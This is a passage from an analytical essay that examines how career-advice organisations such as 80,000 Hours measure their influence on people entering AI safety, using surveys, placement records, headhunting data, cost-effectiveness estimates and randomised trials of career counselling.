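Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, found 80,000 Hours even earlier, by searching the internet for career advice before university. Brewer then read MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*, joined the EA group at Oxford, and argued with friends there who were already interested in AI safety. Someone in the group suggested a summer research fellowship. Brewer later did a fellowship at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, before joining Coefficient Giving.

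When the author asked what had mattered most, Brewer named the people in Oxford and the GovAI fellowship, and guessed that the people in Oxford had led Brewer to take AI safety seriously about six months earlier than otherwise. 80,000 Hours comes first in the story, but Brewer didn't name it here. If Brewer gave the same answer in a survey, 80,000 Hours would get no credit. That would be wrong if its website was the reason Brewer went looking for the Oxford group, but correct if Brewer was certain to join the group anyway.

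Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, credits a career grant and the GovAI fellowship with making him useful much sooner, but thinks he would probably have found his way into AI governance anyway. He could give the same survey answer as someone who would never have entered the field without such help.

### The EA Survey

Rethink Priorities' EA Survey is much larger and more open. In 2024, 2,078 people took part, and none needed a recommendation. But the survey covers the EA community, so it is a poor guide to the AI safety workforce. Only 29% of respondents said their main way of doing good was full-time work on an important cause, and that figure includes causes other than AI safety. Another 27% mainly gave money, and 26% were building skills for later.

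When respondents ticked the factors that had been important for getting involved in effective altruism, 59% chose 80,000 Hours, ahead of personal contacts (45%) and GiveWell (34%). When asked about the largest positive influences on their ability to have an impact, 34% ticked at least one 80,000 Hours service, second only to personal contacts (42%). 80,000 Hours reports both figures in its review of 2023 to mid-2025, but leaves out that the second question covered only the previous 12 months, so someone whose life changed after a call in 2019 had no reason to tick the box in 2024.

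The 34% combines the website, the podcast, the job board and one-to-one advising. Only 7% of people highly engaged in effective altruism, and 3% of the less engaged, named a one-to-one discussion with 80,000 Hours as one of the year's largest influences. But advisers speak to far fewer people than visit the website, so a call may still be more influential than a visit.

Highly engaged respondents are probably more like the people Coefficient Giving surveyed. Of the highly engaged, 61% named personal contacts, 36% named EA conferences and 32% named 80,000 Hours, which ranked third. Less engaged respondents named conferences much less often, so an organisation's rank can depend on how many of them take the survey.

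#### Changes over time

The share of people who say 80,000 Hours was important for getting involved in EA was about 20% in 2014 and 2015. It was 51% in 2020, according to Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 How People Get Involved in EA*, and 58% in 2022, according to *EA Survey 2022*. It rose only to 59% in 2024, although visits to the 80,000 Hours website grew by 44% between 2022 and 2024.

The extra visits may still have had some influence. The question covers a respondent's whole history, so someone who joined in 2016 because of a Peter Singer book will keep giving that answer however much the website improves. New members' answers are better evidence of recent influence. Of the most recent joiners, 25% first heard about effective altruism from 80,000 Hours, compared with 16% of all respondents.

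Newcomers have had less time to come across many influences, so Rethink Priorities also compared each influence's share of all the boxes people ticked. 80,000 Hours accounted for about 15% of the ticks among recent joiners and about 10% among people who joined long ago. On the question about the past 12 months, recent joiners were again more likely to name the website and the one-to-one calls. This may be because career advice is most useful to people who are new. The same pattern could have appeared in any year, even if the importance of 80,000 Hours had never changed.

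#### Causes

Effective altruists work on many problems, so people who join the movement don't necessarily go into AI safety. In the 2022 survey, 66% of people who had come through 80,000 Hours rated global poverty 4 or 5 out of 5 as a priority, compared with 68% of all respondents. For animal welfare, the figures were 36% and 42%. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI first for six years by then, but many of the people it introduced to the movement cared about global poverty or animal welfare. These figures predate its 2025 decision to focus on AGI, and people who join because of its newer material may be different.

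A person who found GiveWell through 80,000 Hours' website and now donates to malaria charities counts towards the 59% as much as Hanna would. We therefore can't read the 59% as the share of AI safety careers that 80,000 Hours influenced.

#### Who heard about the survey

About 18.5% of the 2024 respondents came to the survey through 80,000 Hours, which had promoted it. Excluding these respondents, the share who call 80,000 Hours important for getting involved drops from 59% to 53%, and the share who first heard about effective altruism from 80,000 Hours drops from 16% to 11.5%.

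Excluding everyone who heard about the survey from 80,000 Hours understates its influence, because people it has influenced are more likely to read its newsletter and hear about the survey there. The best estimate is probably between the figures with and without this group. Comparing the two is a useful check, and Coefficient Giving could do something similar by publishing its 2023 results separately for people it found through capacity-building organisations and people it found in other ways.

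### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer evidence about the AI safety workforce is patchy. Kairos runs a research mentorship programme called SPAR and supports university groups through its Pathfinder programme. When it announced that it had raised $50 million, it did what it calls a "shallow retrospective" and identified about 80 people who had taken full-time roles at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. It says it was the "primary mediator" of the route into the field for a very large fraction of them.

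This may be true, but Kairos started from its own participants, so it didn't learn how often people in the field had used its programmes compared with everything else. "Primary mediator" is also Kairos's own judgement. A student who founded an AI safety group with help from Pathfinder might also have had a call with 80,000 Hours and taken a BlueDot course. In a survey like the 2023 one, that student would have named whichever of these came to mind.

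*New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with experienced professionals who were trying to move into the field. Thirteen of them, with an average of 15 years in areas such as technology, law, policy and operations, called it the most complicated career transition they had made. By contrast, most of the people in Coefficient Giving's accounts discovered these ideas at school or university. If the field now needs more managers and operations staff, what drew in 19-year-olds at Cambridge and Harvard may be a poor guide to recruiting them.

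No survey has sampled people in AI safety jobs in 2026 and asked them how they got there. Such a survey could draw names at random from the staff lists of AI companies' safety teams, government institutes, charities and think tanks. Someone who answered a job advertisement without having heard of effective altruism would then be as likely to take part as a former student group organiser.

### Why the shares differ so much

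The table compares the main results.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result for 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's survey, 2020 | 217 people with promising careers, by invitation | Rate 34 influences from a list | No more than 10% of the points |
| Funder's survey, 2023 | 329 people in or near work on catastrophic risks | Name your four most important influences | 20% of people |
| EA Survey, 2024 | EA community | Where did you first hear about EA? Choose one | 16% of people |
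| EA Survey, 2024 | EA community | What had the largest positive influence on your ability to have an impact in the past 12 months? Tick any number | 34% of people |
| EA Survey, 2020, 2022 and 2024 | EA community | What was important for getting involved in EA? Tick any that apply | 51%, 58% and 59% of people |

The three questions from 2024 went to the same community, but the share crediting 80,000 Hours ranged from 16% to 59%. An organisation can much more easily be one of several important factors than the place where someone first heard of an idea. Respondents who ticked any box on the question about getting involved ticked 3.7 on average, and any of those could be 80,000 Hours.

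Limits on the number of answers also affect the results. In 2022, people could name at most three influences on their recent impact. In 2024, Rethink Priorities removed the limit, and the average number of answers rose from 2.4 to 2.7. An organisation that was often a fourth choice would have been named more often even if its influence had stayed the same. Rethink Priorities therefore compared the two years using each influence's share of all answers. The 80,000 Hours job board's share rose from 2.8% to 4.0%, while the share for 80,000 Hours' one-to-one advising fell from 2.5% to 1.8%.

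Prompting probably explains part of the gap between 20% in the 2023 survey and 59% in the EA Survey, because the first group had to think of 80,000 Hours themselves and the second saw its name. But the surveys also reached different people, allowed different numbers of answers, and differed in whether they asked about a career or about joining a movement. The 2020 survey is better evidence on prompting, since the same 217 people answered with and without a list.

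Of these results, the 20% figure comes closest to showing how people entered AI safety, because it concerns career paths, it covers people who work on catastrophic risks, and respondents had to come up with the name themselves. However, it dates from 2023, and capacity-building organisations helped to assemble the sample.

### Why a share is not an effect

In a hypothetical case, 1,000 people interested in AI safety have an advising call, and another 1,000, equally interested and able, don't. Fifty people from each group enter the field, so the calls have not increased the number of entrants. If 20 of the 50 who had a call describe it as one of their main influences, a survey of all 100 entrants will still find that 20% count a call among their main influences.

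If instead only 30 of the people without a call had entered, the calls would have added 20 careers. There would be 80 entrants, and if 16 of them named the adviser, the survey result would again be 20%. The survey can't distinguish the two cases because it leaves out the 1,900 or so people who did something else.

In its 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy planned to ask respondents whether another event would have had a similar effect if a given influence had been absent. None of its four scores uses the answers, which is understandable because people find the question very hard. As a result, the scores measure how important an influence felt but don't account for whether something else would have taken its place.

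Surveys can also understate the influence of career advice. A student may credit a university group without ever learning that its organiser started it on the advice of 80,000 Hours. Respondents in 2020 could say that something had hindered them, but negative answers were rare for almost every item. Rose warns that people whom an organisation had put off completely would not have been in the sample.

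Open Philanthropy's staff had thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts were more than 100 times as influential as the rest, but the most influential items on its list got only about 40 times as many points as the least influential. Staff didn't adjust the points or shares for size or cost, so a volunteer-run group that helped ten people would score far below an organisation that spent millions to help 50. A funder would need to know what each one costs before deciding which to expand.

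The shares also don't account for what people gave up, such as the patients a doctor would otherwise have helped. One reader of the 2026 post asked whether it made sense to move people with ten years of experience in public health or in feeding the homeless into AI safety. Another replied that some people should stay in their fields, but that two doctors with a public health background were now doing exceptional work on AI risk.

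### People the surveys miss

The largest gap is the lack of data on people who met the same influences but didn't enter the field. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes one student organiser's attempt to learn about them directly. The organiser asked participants about their career plans at the first session of a course and again at the seventh. The answers hardly changed between the first survey, which had 22 responses, and the second, which had 16. The organiser thought the group might have had a modest effect on people's plans but probably not a large one.

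This result comes from one small group, and the six missing responses make the comparison unreliable. Still, it contrasts sharply with the 25% who listed a university group in 2023. Both results can easily be true, since many groups may change almost nobody's plans while a few send many people into the field. In the 2020 survey, the groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard accounted for roughly half of the impact that respondents attributed to all EA groups. A student who starts a group elsewhere can probably expect results closer to the organiser's than the 25% suggests.

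The same applies to advising. We know that 66 people in the 2023 sample named 80,000 Hours as a main influence, but not how many people with similar backgrounds used its services and stayed in their old careers. The second number would be more useful to someone deciding whether to apply for a call.

Other people are missing because the funder and its contacts didn't know them. In 2020, the few people who ignored the invitation seemed more likely to be on the fringes of Open Philanthropy's network, and people entirely outside it weren't invited. The survey could easily have missed an engineer who moved into AI safety from within a large technology company, or a civil servant whose department assigned her to AI policy. Such people may be less likely to have used EA career advice, and if so, their absence makes that advice look more important than it is.

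*Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* collects several older surveys, from 2021 and 2022, that included people outside these networks. In one, Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 AI researchers, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Some of the researchers thought the problem was important and said they would work on it, while others felt unqualified. Far more researchers have probably heard of alignment by now, but in those years an adviser could have made a large difference just by telling the right people that the field existed.

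In early 2021, the charity AI Safety Support surveyed people who were interested in the field and asked some of them why they weren't working on it. One of the people who worked on the survey estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. She also recalled that a substantial fraction, somewhere between 20% and 70%, had asked for advice or resources that already existed but that they didn't know where to find. A survey of people who had entered the field would not have included them.

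## Placement records and reports from employers

It is easier to establish whether someone got a job than what influenced them, because both the person and the employer can confirm the hire. An organisation that counts placements instead of stated plans still needs a way to find out about those placements.

### The job board

80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found positions through its job board in 2024. When it published its review in September 2025, it knew of another 40 who had found positions in 2025. These positions include volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs. The 2025 figure is probably lower because the year wasn't over and people often report a new job late or never, rather than because the board was getting worse. 80,000 Hours thinks its records may understate placements by up to a factor of three, which would put the 2024 total at most at about 430.

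Even 430 placements would be only one for every 2,300 or so of the 961,519 clicks on vacancies that year, and the known placements come to one for every 6,800. A small change in who clicks could easily affect placements more than a large change in the number of clicks.

80,000 Hours later surveyed 91 employers to look for missing placements and learned of about 181 new ones, according to its update on the second half of 2025. "New" seems to mean new to its records, which go back to 2018, so we shouldn't read the 181 as growth from 142. But this one survey found more placements than 80,000 Hours had known of for the whole of 2024, which supports its view that it had been missing many.

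Among the 45 employers that gave usable answers about their applicants, roughly 20.8% of top candidates came from the job board. Employers said the number of weaker applicants from the board had grown since 2024, but their median satisfaction with it was still 8 out of 10.

#### What an employer can know

An employer can report how Hanna compared with the other applicants, which she is unlikely to know herself. It can also say whether it had heard of her before, and how much time it spent reading applications from people it was never going to hire. A survey of successful applicants wouldn't measure that time. If a job board sends an employer 200 applications and one of them is excellent, the placement record will show a success but not the several days the employer spent finding it.

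Employers know much less about what an applicant would have done without the board. Suppose two of an employer's ten top candidates found the vacancy on the 80,000 Hours board, but one of them also reads the employer's newsletter and would have seen it there a day later. The board supplied 20% of the top candidates but added only one person. The 20.8% figure probably overstates what the board added in the same way, by an amount that depends on how many applicants would have found the vacancies elsewhere. It's also unclear whether the employers without usable answers would have given a higher or lower figure.

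### Headhunting

Headhunting gets closer to the counterfactual because it starts with the employer. According to 80,000 Hours' August 2026 job advertisement, *Headhunting Associate / Specialist*, a search typically begins with a 15–30 minute call with the hiring manager. The headhunter uses an AI model to draw up criteria for the role, looks through the top 100 to 300 people in the database, and sends the manager the best of them. The manager can then invite these people to apply or ask them to suggest someone else.

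Between 2023 and its 2025 review, 80,000 Hours ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search had made some difference, about one for every 20 searches. Some of the searches were recent, so more hires may have followed.

80,000 Hours recorded 15 cases in 2025, counting only those in which the employer hired someone it wasn't otherwise considering and who hadn't applied through another route. This is a much better test than asking Hanna whether the headhunters helped her, because it excludes cases where the list only repeated a name the employer already had. A candidate usually can't know whether that happened.

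80,000 Hours also said these 15 people took roles that "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled", but that doesn't follow from the rule. The security group may never have heard of Hanna and still have had a good second choice among the people who applied in the usual way.

Some evidence suggests that employers do find other people. De Santis reported that roughly half of those eventually hired for roles the headhunters worked on had never been in the database, so the headhunters couldn't have suggested them and employers found them another way. We don't know how good these hires were, though a good second choice is probably harder to find for senior operations posts than for junior research ones.

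The rule also doesn't show what the candidate would have done without the headhunters. Hanna had already applied for nine jobs in the field. She might have got another one by the summer, or seen the security group's vacancy a week after the headhunters sent her name. In either case, the search would only have moved her a few months sooner. It would help a lot if, at the time of hiring, the headhunter asked the manager who else they would have hired and asked the new employee where else they were applying.

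The rule can also miss real effects. A manager might already have Hanna's application but take her seriously only after a headhunter recommends her. She wouldn't count, even if the recommendation got her the job.

From 2025 to August 2026, the service helped place more than 40 people. 80,000 Hours didn't say whether all of them met the rule, so we can't treat the 40 as a continuation of the 15. In the latest quarter, hiring managers contacted suggested candidates more than 2,000 times, about three times the usual number. They made an average of 11 contacts per search, which suggests that they thought the lists were worth using. But most contacts don't lead to a job, and it will take time to find out how many of these did.

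### How 80,000 Hours changed its mind about advertising

A headhunting search can lead to a job within months. Advertising takes far longer, so it is easy to spend a lot on it before finding out whether it works.

80,000 Hours raised its marketing spending from about $120,000 in 2021 to $2.65 million in 2022. The largest items were free books for new newsletter subscribers ($1.04 million) and sponsorship of selected content creators ($910,000). Staff used newsletter sign-ups as a goal for much of this work because they were easy to count and subscribers had spent about twice as long on the website as other people. Sign-ups rose from 30,000 in 2021 to 167,000 in 2022.

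People took about two years on average to change their career plans after first hearing of 80,000 Hours. The best evidence from actual careers came from a few advertisements in 2017. Eighteen months after the ads ran, 70 people who had first found 80,000 Hours through them said their plans had changed, and at least one person had moved into a career that staff were especially excited about.

Staff also compared the new users with control groups of people who had found 80,000 Hours in other ways. On almost every measure, the new users were significantly less inclined to change careers to work on the problems the organisation prioritised. 80,000 Hours had expected this and allowed for it in its calculations, and it still thought the spending was worthwhile.

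It went on to spend the $4.8 million described earlier. In the second quarter of 2025, staff judged the advertising too expensive for the users it brought in and cut the budget. By then, the people recruited in 2022 had had more than two years to change careers. The book giveaway continued because the analysis provided no evidence against it.

80,000 Hours reported this conclusion without the supporting figures, so outsiders can't tell how much it was based on actual careers and how much on early signs of promise. But this is a good example of measurement changing a decision, and 80,000 Hours didn't need to work out exactly how many careers it had changed. If the analysis was right, the comparison with control groups was a better guide in early 2023 than the number of sign-ups.

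### Other advisers' figures

In *We grew ~10x last year* (2026), Probably Good reported that over roughly a year and a half it had helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers, more than 190 change their plans, and more than 380 take some positive step, such as volunteering, donating or going to an event. An organisation could truthfully give any of these as the number of people it had helped, so readers need to know which outcome a figure counts.

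Probably Good also described the 85 transitions as 17 times the number in its previous evaluation period. The earlier number was only about five, so the multiple reflects that small starting point more than how well the advice works.

A reader asked Probably Good how it decides what would have happened without its help. It replied that it asks people how likely they were to make the change anyway, and also considers their comments and which of its services they used. It called this method "very much a work in progress". Its count of jobs may therefore be sound, but its estimate of its own role still depends on the same kind of guess as a survey of plan changes. Employers sometimes provide part of the evidence. Under the same post, Aidan Alexander thanked Probably Good for helping the first person hired by FarmKind, a charity that raises money for farmed animals, find out about the charity.

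High Impact Professionals helps experienced people change careers, mainly through a six-week programme. It estimated that in 2025, with the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff, it had supported more than 50 transitions, compared with 36 in 2024. Its transitions have included taking a job at an existing organisation, founding a charity, and starting a company to donate the proceeds. The count includes people who start a charity, even if the charity closes a year later.

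In 2025, High Impact Professionals removed a small number of past transitions that had not happened. It must have counted those people before they started their new work. Correcting the record is good practice, and it gives readers a reason to ask other organisations whether they count a job when someone accepts it, starts it or is still there a year later.

Like the 80,000 Hours job board, High Impact Professionals has difficulty finding out about hires. In an earlier report, it said it knew of 12 hires through its directory of people looking for work, but expected the true number to be higher because not everyone reports back.

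| Service | Period | Reported result | Causes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours job board | 2024 | 142 known placements | AI, global health, animal welfare, climate change and others |
| 80,000 Hours headhunting | 2025 to August 2026 | More than 40 placements | Mainly AI safety and governance, including some biosecurity |
| Probably Good | Late 2024 to May 2026 | More than 85 transitions | A broad range |
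| High Impact Professionals | 2025 | More than 50 transitions | Global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks |

Only the headhunting figure mostly concerns AI safety. As of 2025, High Impact Professionals had reported a total of 88 transitions across the three areas in the table, according to Giving What We Can's *High Impact Professionals*. Without a breakdown by cause, we can't tell how many of those people went into AI safety.

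80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, but would keep junior ones. A larger share of future placements should therefore be in AI, and total placements could fall even if the board sends as many people into AI safety as before.

### Advisers who specialise in AI safety

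Advisers who work only on AI safety could avoid the problem of mixed causes, but they have mostly published figures about calls. In its article on career transitions, Successif counted sessions and the people who had them. Arkose, a small charity that closed in 2025, reported a little more than that.

Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals, such as professors and research engineers. Of those who gave feedback straight after their first call, 78% said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so about 41% of all the people Arkose spoke to gave a favourable answer. The calls averaged 37 minutes, and people who have just finished one can only predict whether it will accelerate their involvement.

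Arkose sent another form six months later, and people reported concrete steps they had taken since the call. When a reader asked whether Arkose had tracked career changes or published research, Arkose said that privacy concerns made it hard to share specific successes.

Arkose's calls did have one advantage as evidence. Arkose found 62% of the people it spoke to by emailing researchers and engineers whose work had appeared at leading machine learning conferences, and it judged that 46% of this group had known nothing about AI safety before the call. They were much less likely than applicants to 80,000 Hours to be entering the field already, so if one of them started working on AI safety, the call deserves more of the credit.

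Arkose considered it a great outcome to bring a senior researcher's involvement forward by one to three months. A placement record would usually miss this. A professor who moves half of her laboratory onto AI safety, for example, still has the same job at the same university. An evaluator would have to look at what she works on, perhaps by comparing her publications and grant applications before and after the advising call.

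Several funders told Arkose that it was close to meeting their standard, but it couldn't raise enough to continue. They gave it little feedback, so we don't know whether better evidence that it had changed people's careers would have saved it.

### Putting a dollar value on career changes

Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (August 2026) announced about $13.1 million in grants to 28 organisations that help people into high-impact careers. It estimated that every dollar would create about $5,500 of social benefit. The most common kind of grant went to advisers and fellowships connected with effective altruism. For these grants, staff looked at how many career transitions a programme could bring about for its budget and compared the result with their minimum required return.

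Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* defines its unit as the benefit of giving $1 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Giving $1 to someone who earns $500 a year counts as 100 units, because it is worth far more to that person, and a year of healthy life counts as about 100,000. The minimum return is around 2,000 units per dollar, or a healthy year for every $50. At 5,500 units per dollar, a healthy year costs about $18.

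Suppose a programme costs $200,000 and 20 people change careers, ten of whom would not have done so without it. Each additional career then costs $20,000. To reach a return of 5,500, each of those careers must be worth 110 million units, the same as 1,100 years of healthy life. If only three of the 20 changes were additional, the return drops to 1,650, which is below the minimum. A funder could check all 20 jobs and still not know whether the grant was good, because that depends on how many of the changes would have happened anyway and on the value of each career.

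Coefficient Giving calls its figures "early and uncertain". They are forecasts of what the grants will achieve, and they cover about 85% of the grants, weighted by size. Staff also found that applicants varied widely in how they tracked outcomes, and are considering a project to set clearer standards. There is also reason to expect the true return to be lower, because Coefficient Giving chose these 28 organisations from 474 applications partly because their estimates looked good, and a group chosen that way tends to include some whose estimates were too high.

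The $5,500 figure is also weak evidence about advice on AI safety careers. Thirteen of the grants support work across several causes, and the other 15 focus on one or two, most often global health and development. One grant goes to the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in the governments of poorer countries. The grant will fund an attempt to measure the fellowship's long-term effects on careers and institutions.

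## Randomised trials of career advice

An organisation can measure how many career changes would have happened anyway by choosing at random which suitable applicants get advice. Suppose 200 good applicants want a call and the advisers have time for 100. If staff pick the most promising 100, those people will probably do better afterwards even if the call is useless, which is called a selection effect. If staff choose at random, both groups will have roughly the same share of people who are determined, well connected or about to quit their jobs anyway, even if nobody recorded those things. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the offer of a call or from chance, and statisticians can work out how large a difference chance is likely to produce. The evaluator can see what similar people did without a call, so there is no need to ask those who had one what they would have done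 otherwise.

AI safety advisers do not appear to have published a randomised trial of their advice, and 80,000 Hours did not include one among the six kinds of evidence listed in its 2022 review. The closest tests come from Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that helps people find work protecting animals. It ran one trial of a careers advice call similar to those 80,000 Hours offers, and another of an online course.

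### A call and a course

*Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* (Harris, 2021) reports the results of both trials. Harris co-founded the charity and so had an interest in the outcome. But the charity publicly registered both studies before running them, which makes it harder to select the most flattering results afterwards. It also published its anonymised data.

The course covered animal advocacy, effective altruism and career strategy, and ended with help writing a career plan. In each trial, half the applicants were invited to take part and the other half got an email apologising that the charity couldn't offer them the service.

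| | One-to-one call | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 1 hour | About 9 weeks |
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| Invited | 68 | 161 |
| Turned away | 66 | 160 |
| Took part | 62 had a call | 120 completed at least 10%, 42 completed all of it |
| Staff time, including setting up | 15 weeks | 10 weeks |

Six months after people applied, the charity surveyed both groups about their attitudes (such as which causes they thought most important), their career plans, their career-related behaviour (such as applying for a job), and how much good they now expected to do. Because the six months began with the application, people who took the course had about four months at most to act on what they had learned.

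Among people who answered the survey, Harris compared everyone invited to the course, including those who didn't take part, with everyone turned away. This may understate the course's effect on people who finish it, but it is the right comparison. The 42 people who completed the course were probably unusually keen, so comparing only them with the control group would bring back the selection effect.

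### Attitudes, behaviour and jobs

The call seemed to affect what people did. Those invited scored 1.05 points higher on career-related behaviour than those turned away. The share who said they had found a new role in which they could help animals was about ten percentage points higher, a difference of about seven people among the 68 invited. The differences were similar for substantially changing their giving or volunteering, having several in-depth conversations about their career plans, and joining a directory of people interested in animal advocacy. The new roles matter much more than the outcomes that an adviser can produce very easily, such as in-depth conversations about career plans, since the call is itself one.

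People invited to a call also rated their expected impact 0.48 points higher. Harris compared this to a quarter of them moving up one step on the scale, for example from "no change" to "somewhat higher impact".

For the course, Harris highlighted a difference of 0.67 points in career plans. About two in ten more people reported a small change in their long-term plans, or one in ten a substantial change. The call had a similar effect on plans, but that trial had fewer people, so the difference was not statistically significant. Neither service had much effect on attitudes. Harris was a little disappointed but not too worried, because someone can already care about animals and just need a better idea of how to help them.

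Rethink Priorities reanalysed the data using other methods. The effects were about the same size, but none was statistically significant, meaning that the range of plausible values around each estimate included zero.

All these results are self-reported. To measure changes in actual jobs, Harris also compared people's roles on LinkedIn when they applied with their roles in late July or early August 2021, between 7.5 and 13 months later. People can't drop out of this comparison by ignoring a survey, and they have less opportunity to flatter the charity. Harris found the results promising for both services, but warned that judging roles from LinkedIn is subjective and that most people probably hadn't had time to carry out their plans. According to an outside review by Stumpe (2024) in *Charity Evaluation*, the charity expects its help to take 6 to 24 months to produce a measurable result. The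 evidence that the services changed people's jobs is therefore weaker than the evidence that they changed plans and small actions, which was itself not strong.

### The people who didn't answer

A lottery makes two groups alike at the start, but they may no longer be alike if different kinds of people in each group answer the follow-up survey. This was the most serious problem in both trials. A commenter who had helped with the research pointed out that many people had dropped out, more from the control groups than from the invited groups. The people who remained in the two groups also seemed to differ in traits recorded before the lottery, which suggests that the dropout wasn't random.

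Differences in who answers the survey can make advice that has no effect look useful or harmful. Suppose there are 100 people in each group and 20 in each change jobs. In the invited group, 80 people answer, including all 20 who changed jobs, so the measured rate of job changes is 25%. In the control group, only 60 answer. If they include ten of the people who changed jobs, the rate is 17% and the advice looks useful. If they include all 20, the rate is 33% and the advice looks harmful.

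The commenter suggested a bounding method that Lee published in 2009. In the first version of the example, the evaluator would remove 20 of the invited group's 80 answers so that both groups have the same response rate. Removing the 20 people who changed jobs leaves a job-change rate of 0%, while removing 20 who didn't leaves 33%. The control group's rate is 17%, so the effect could be anywhere from a decrease of 17 percentage points to an increase of 17. These bounds show the uncertainty but are too wide to help anyone decide whether to fund the advice.

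Harris ran further analyses that gave some reassurance that the services had caused the differences, but still called the results "tentative evidence of positive effects". The commenter would have been even more tentative, which seems right because the reanalysis produced no significant result.

### What the charity did next

Harris guessed that the call had slightly more effect per person but that the course was slightly more cost-effective. The call took about 3.5 times as much staff time per applicant. In a rough model, the course was about twice as cost-effective as the call once scaled up, but Harris gave the exact figures little weight because small changes in the inputs changed them greatly. Applicants for calls also tended to know more about effective altruism already, so we can't tell which service would have done more for the same person.

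The charity kept both services but later relied mostly on interviews with people who had found jobs. On that evidence, the calls were more cost-effective. Stumpe reports that by late 2023 each placement, adjusted for importance and counterfactuals, had cost $3,056 through the calls and $6,335 through the course. These figures don't settle which service was better, because the interviews counted only placements and depended partly on people's guesses about what they would have done anyway.

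Stumpe calculated that raising every guess about the charity's counterfactual influence by 0.1 would increase its total from 39.9 adjusted placements to 50.5, while lowering every guess by 0.1 would cut it to 29.9. A good trial could reduce this uncertainty.

Animal Advocacy Careers (2022) described the trial less cautiously when advertising its course. It reported that about 7% of participants in the first three cohorts had started a new paid role in effective animal advocacy within six months of signing up. It acknowledged that some would have done so anyway, but said its study suggested the course made people more likely to start a relevant job, which is a stronger claim than the reanalysis supports. It also gave no matching figure for the people turned away. If 5% of them had found such a role, the course would have added about two percentage points.

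### Research on career counselling

Psychologists have studied career counselling for decades, mostly among students and ordinary clients. *Effectiveness of career choice interventions* (Whiston, Li and colleagues, 2017) combined many of these studies in a meta-analysis. People who had counselling scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than people who hadn't. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with counselling scored higher than about 63% of people without it.

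The outcomes included how settled people were on a career, how confident they felt about choosing one, and what support and barriers they saw around them. Nargiza and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of school-based career guidance interventions*, found a similar effect among school students of 0.42 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.65) across nine studies with 1,433 participants. The latest evidence, *Do Online Career Counseling Interventions Work?* (2026), covers 14 studies and 1,721 people, but its outcomes are also psychological, and some of its studies used designs weaker than an experiment.

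The literature is good evidence that counselling helps people feel surer about their careers, though Stumpe took it as strong evidence that advice improves plans and career outcomes. An AI safety adviser does not always want people to feel surer. Neel Nanda was still expecting to go into finance when his adviser encouraged him to explore AI safety. Someone who starts an advising call determined to stay in banking and leaves with doubts would score lower on decidedness, even if the call later leads to an excellent career in AI security.

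Flynn describes an older meta-analysis that compared formats. Individual counselling had an average effect of 0.74, group counselling 0.62, and materials without a counsellor only 0.10. The individual counselling averaged about an hour and a half, not much longer than an advising call. Whiston and colleagues' much lower overall figure suggests that the older numbers are too high, but the gap between formats is large and gives some support to the idea that a call changes a person more than an article does.

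### When one person's job is another's loss

Even a perfect trial of advising calls could mislead a funder. If the people who got calls find more jobs only by taking ones the control group would otherwise have got, an evaluator comparing the two groups would find a large benefit, although the calls would not have increased the number of people with jobs.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, tested for this in France with nearly 30,000 young job-seekers. Most were in their mid-twenties, with at least two years of higher education and no stable work for at least six months. Private agencies offered them intensive counselling for up to a year, and the government paid the agencies up to €2,100 per person for meeting targets such as placing someone in a lasting job.

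The researchers used two lotteries. The first set the share of job-seekers who would be offered counselling in each of 235 local labour markets: none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all. The second determined who got the offer. Some people without the offer therefore lived in areas where their competitors were getting help, while others lived in areas where nobody was. If counselling only moves jobs from one person to another, people without it should do worse in areas where others have it.

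After eight months, people offered counselling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have long-term work than others in the same areas, according to J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*, a summary by a network of researchers who run randomised evaluations. But those others were 2.1 points less likely to have it than people in areas without the programme, against whom the people offered counselling gained only about 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant.

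If half of the 1,000 job-seekers in an area were offered counselling, an ordinary trial comparing the two halves would show about 12 extra jobs from the offer. But compared with an area that had no counselling, the 500 people offered it would have only about two more jobs, and the other 500 would have about ten fewer. This calculation applies averages from many areas to one invented area, and the estimates are too imprecise to show that counselling reduces employment. It does show why a positive result from an ordinary trial is not enough to establish that counselling increases total employment.

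In the most competitive job markets, people in programme areas who weren't offered help were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have long-term work than people in areas with no programme. Within programme areas, the advantage of people who were offered help was gone after 12 months. Only 35% of people offered help took it up, so most of that group faced the extra competition without being helped.

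Displacement is easy to miss. A preliminary summary, J-PAL's *Job Placement and Displacement* (2011), reported that the counselling did not displace other young people, but the final analysis found that it did. The true displacement could be larger than the final figure, because people outside the study could also have lost jobs to those who had counselling. In slides from May 2012, Crépon and colleagues noted that young graduates may also compete with other job-seekers.

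### From animal advocacy and France to AI safety

The French result is most relevant to junior research posts in AI safety, where helping one graduate write a better application may only mean that another is rejected. It is less relevant to senior posts that would otherwise have stayed empty. The French researchers measured whether people had work, not how well they did it, so their result leaves out any gain from hiring someone better than the runner-up.

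The French design would be hard to repeat in AI safety. Researchers could assign advice by city or university, but graduates of Leeds and Toronto may apply for the same job in London, so people in the untreated areas would also face the extra competition.

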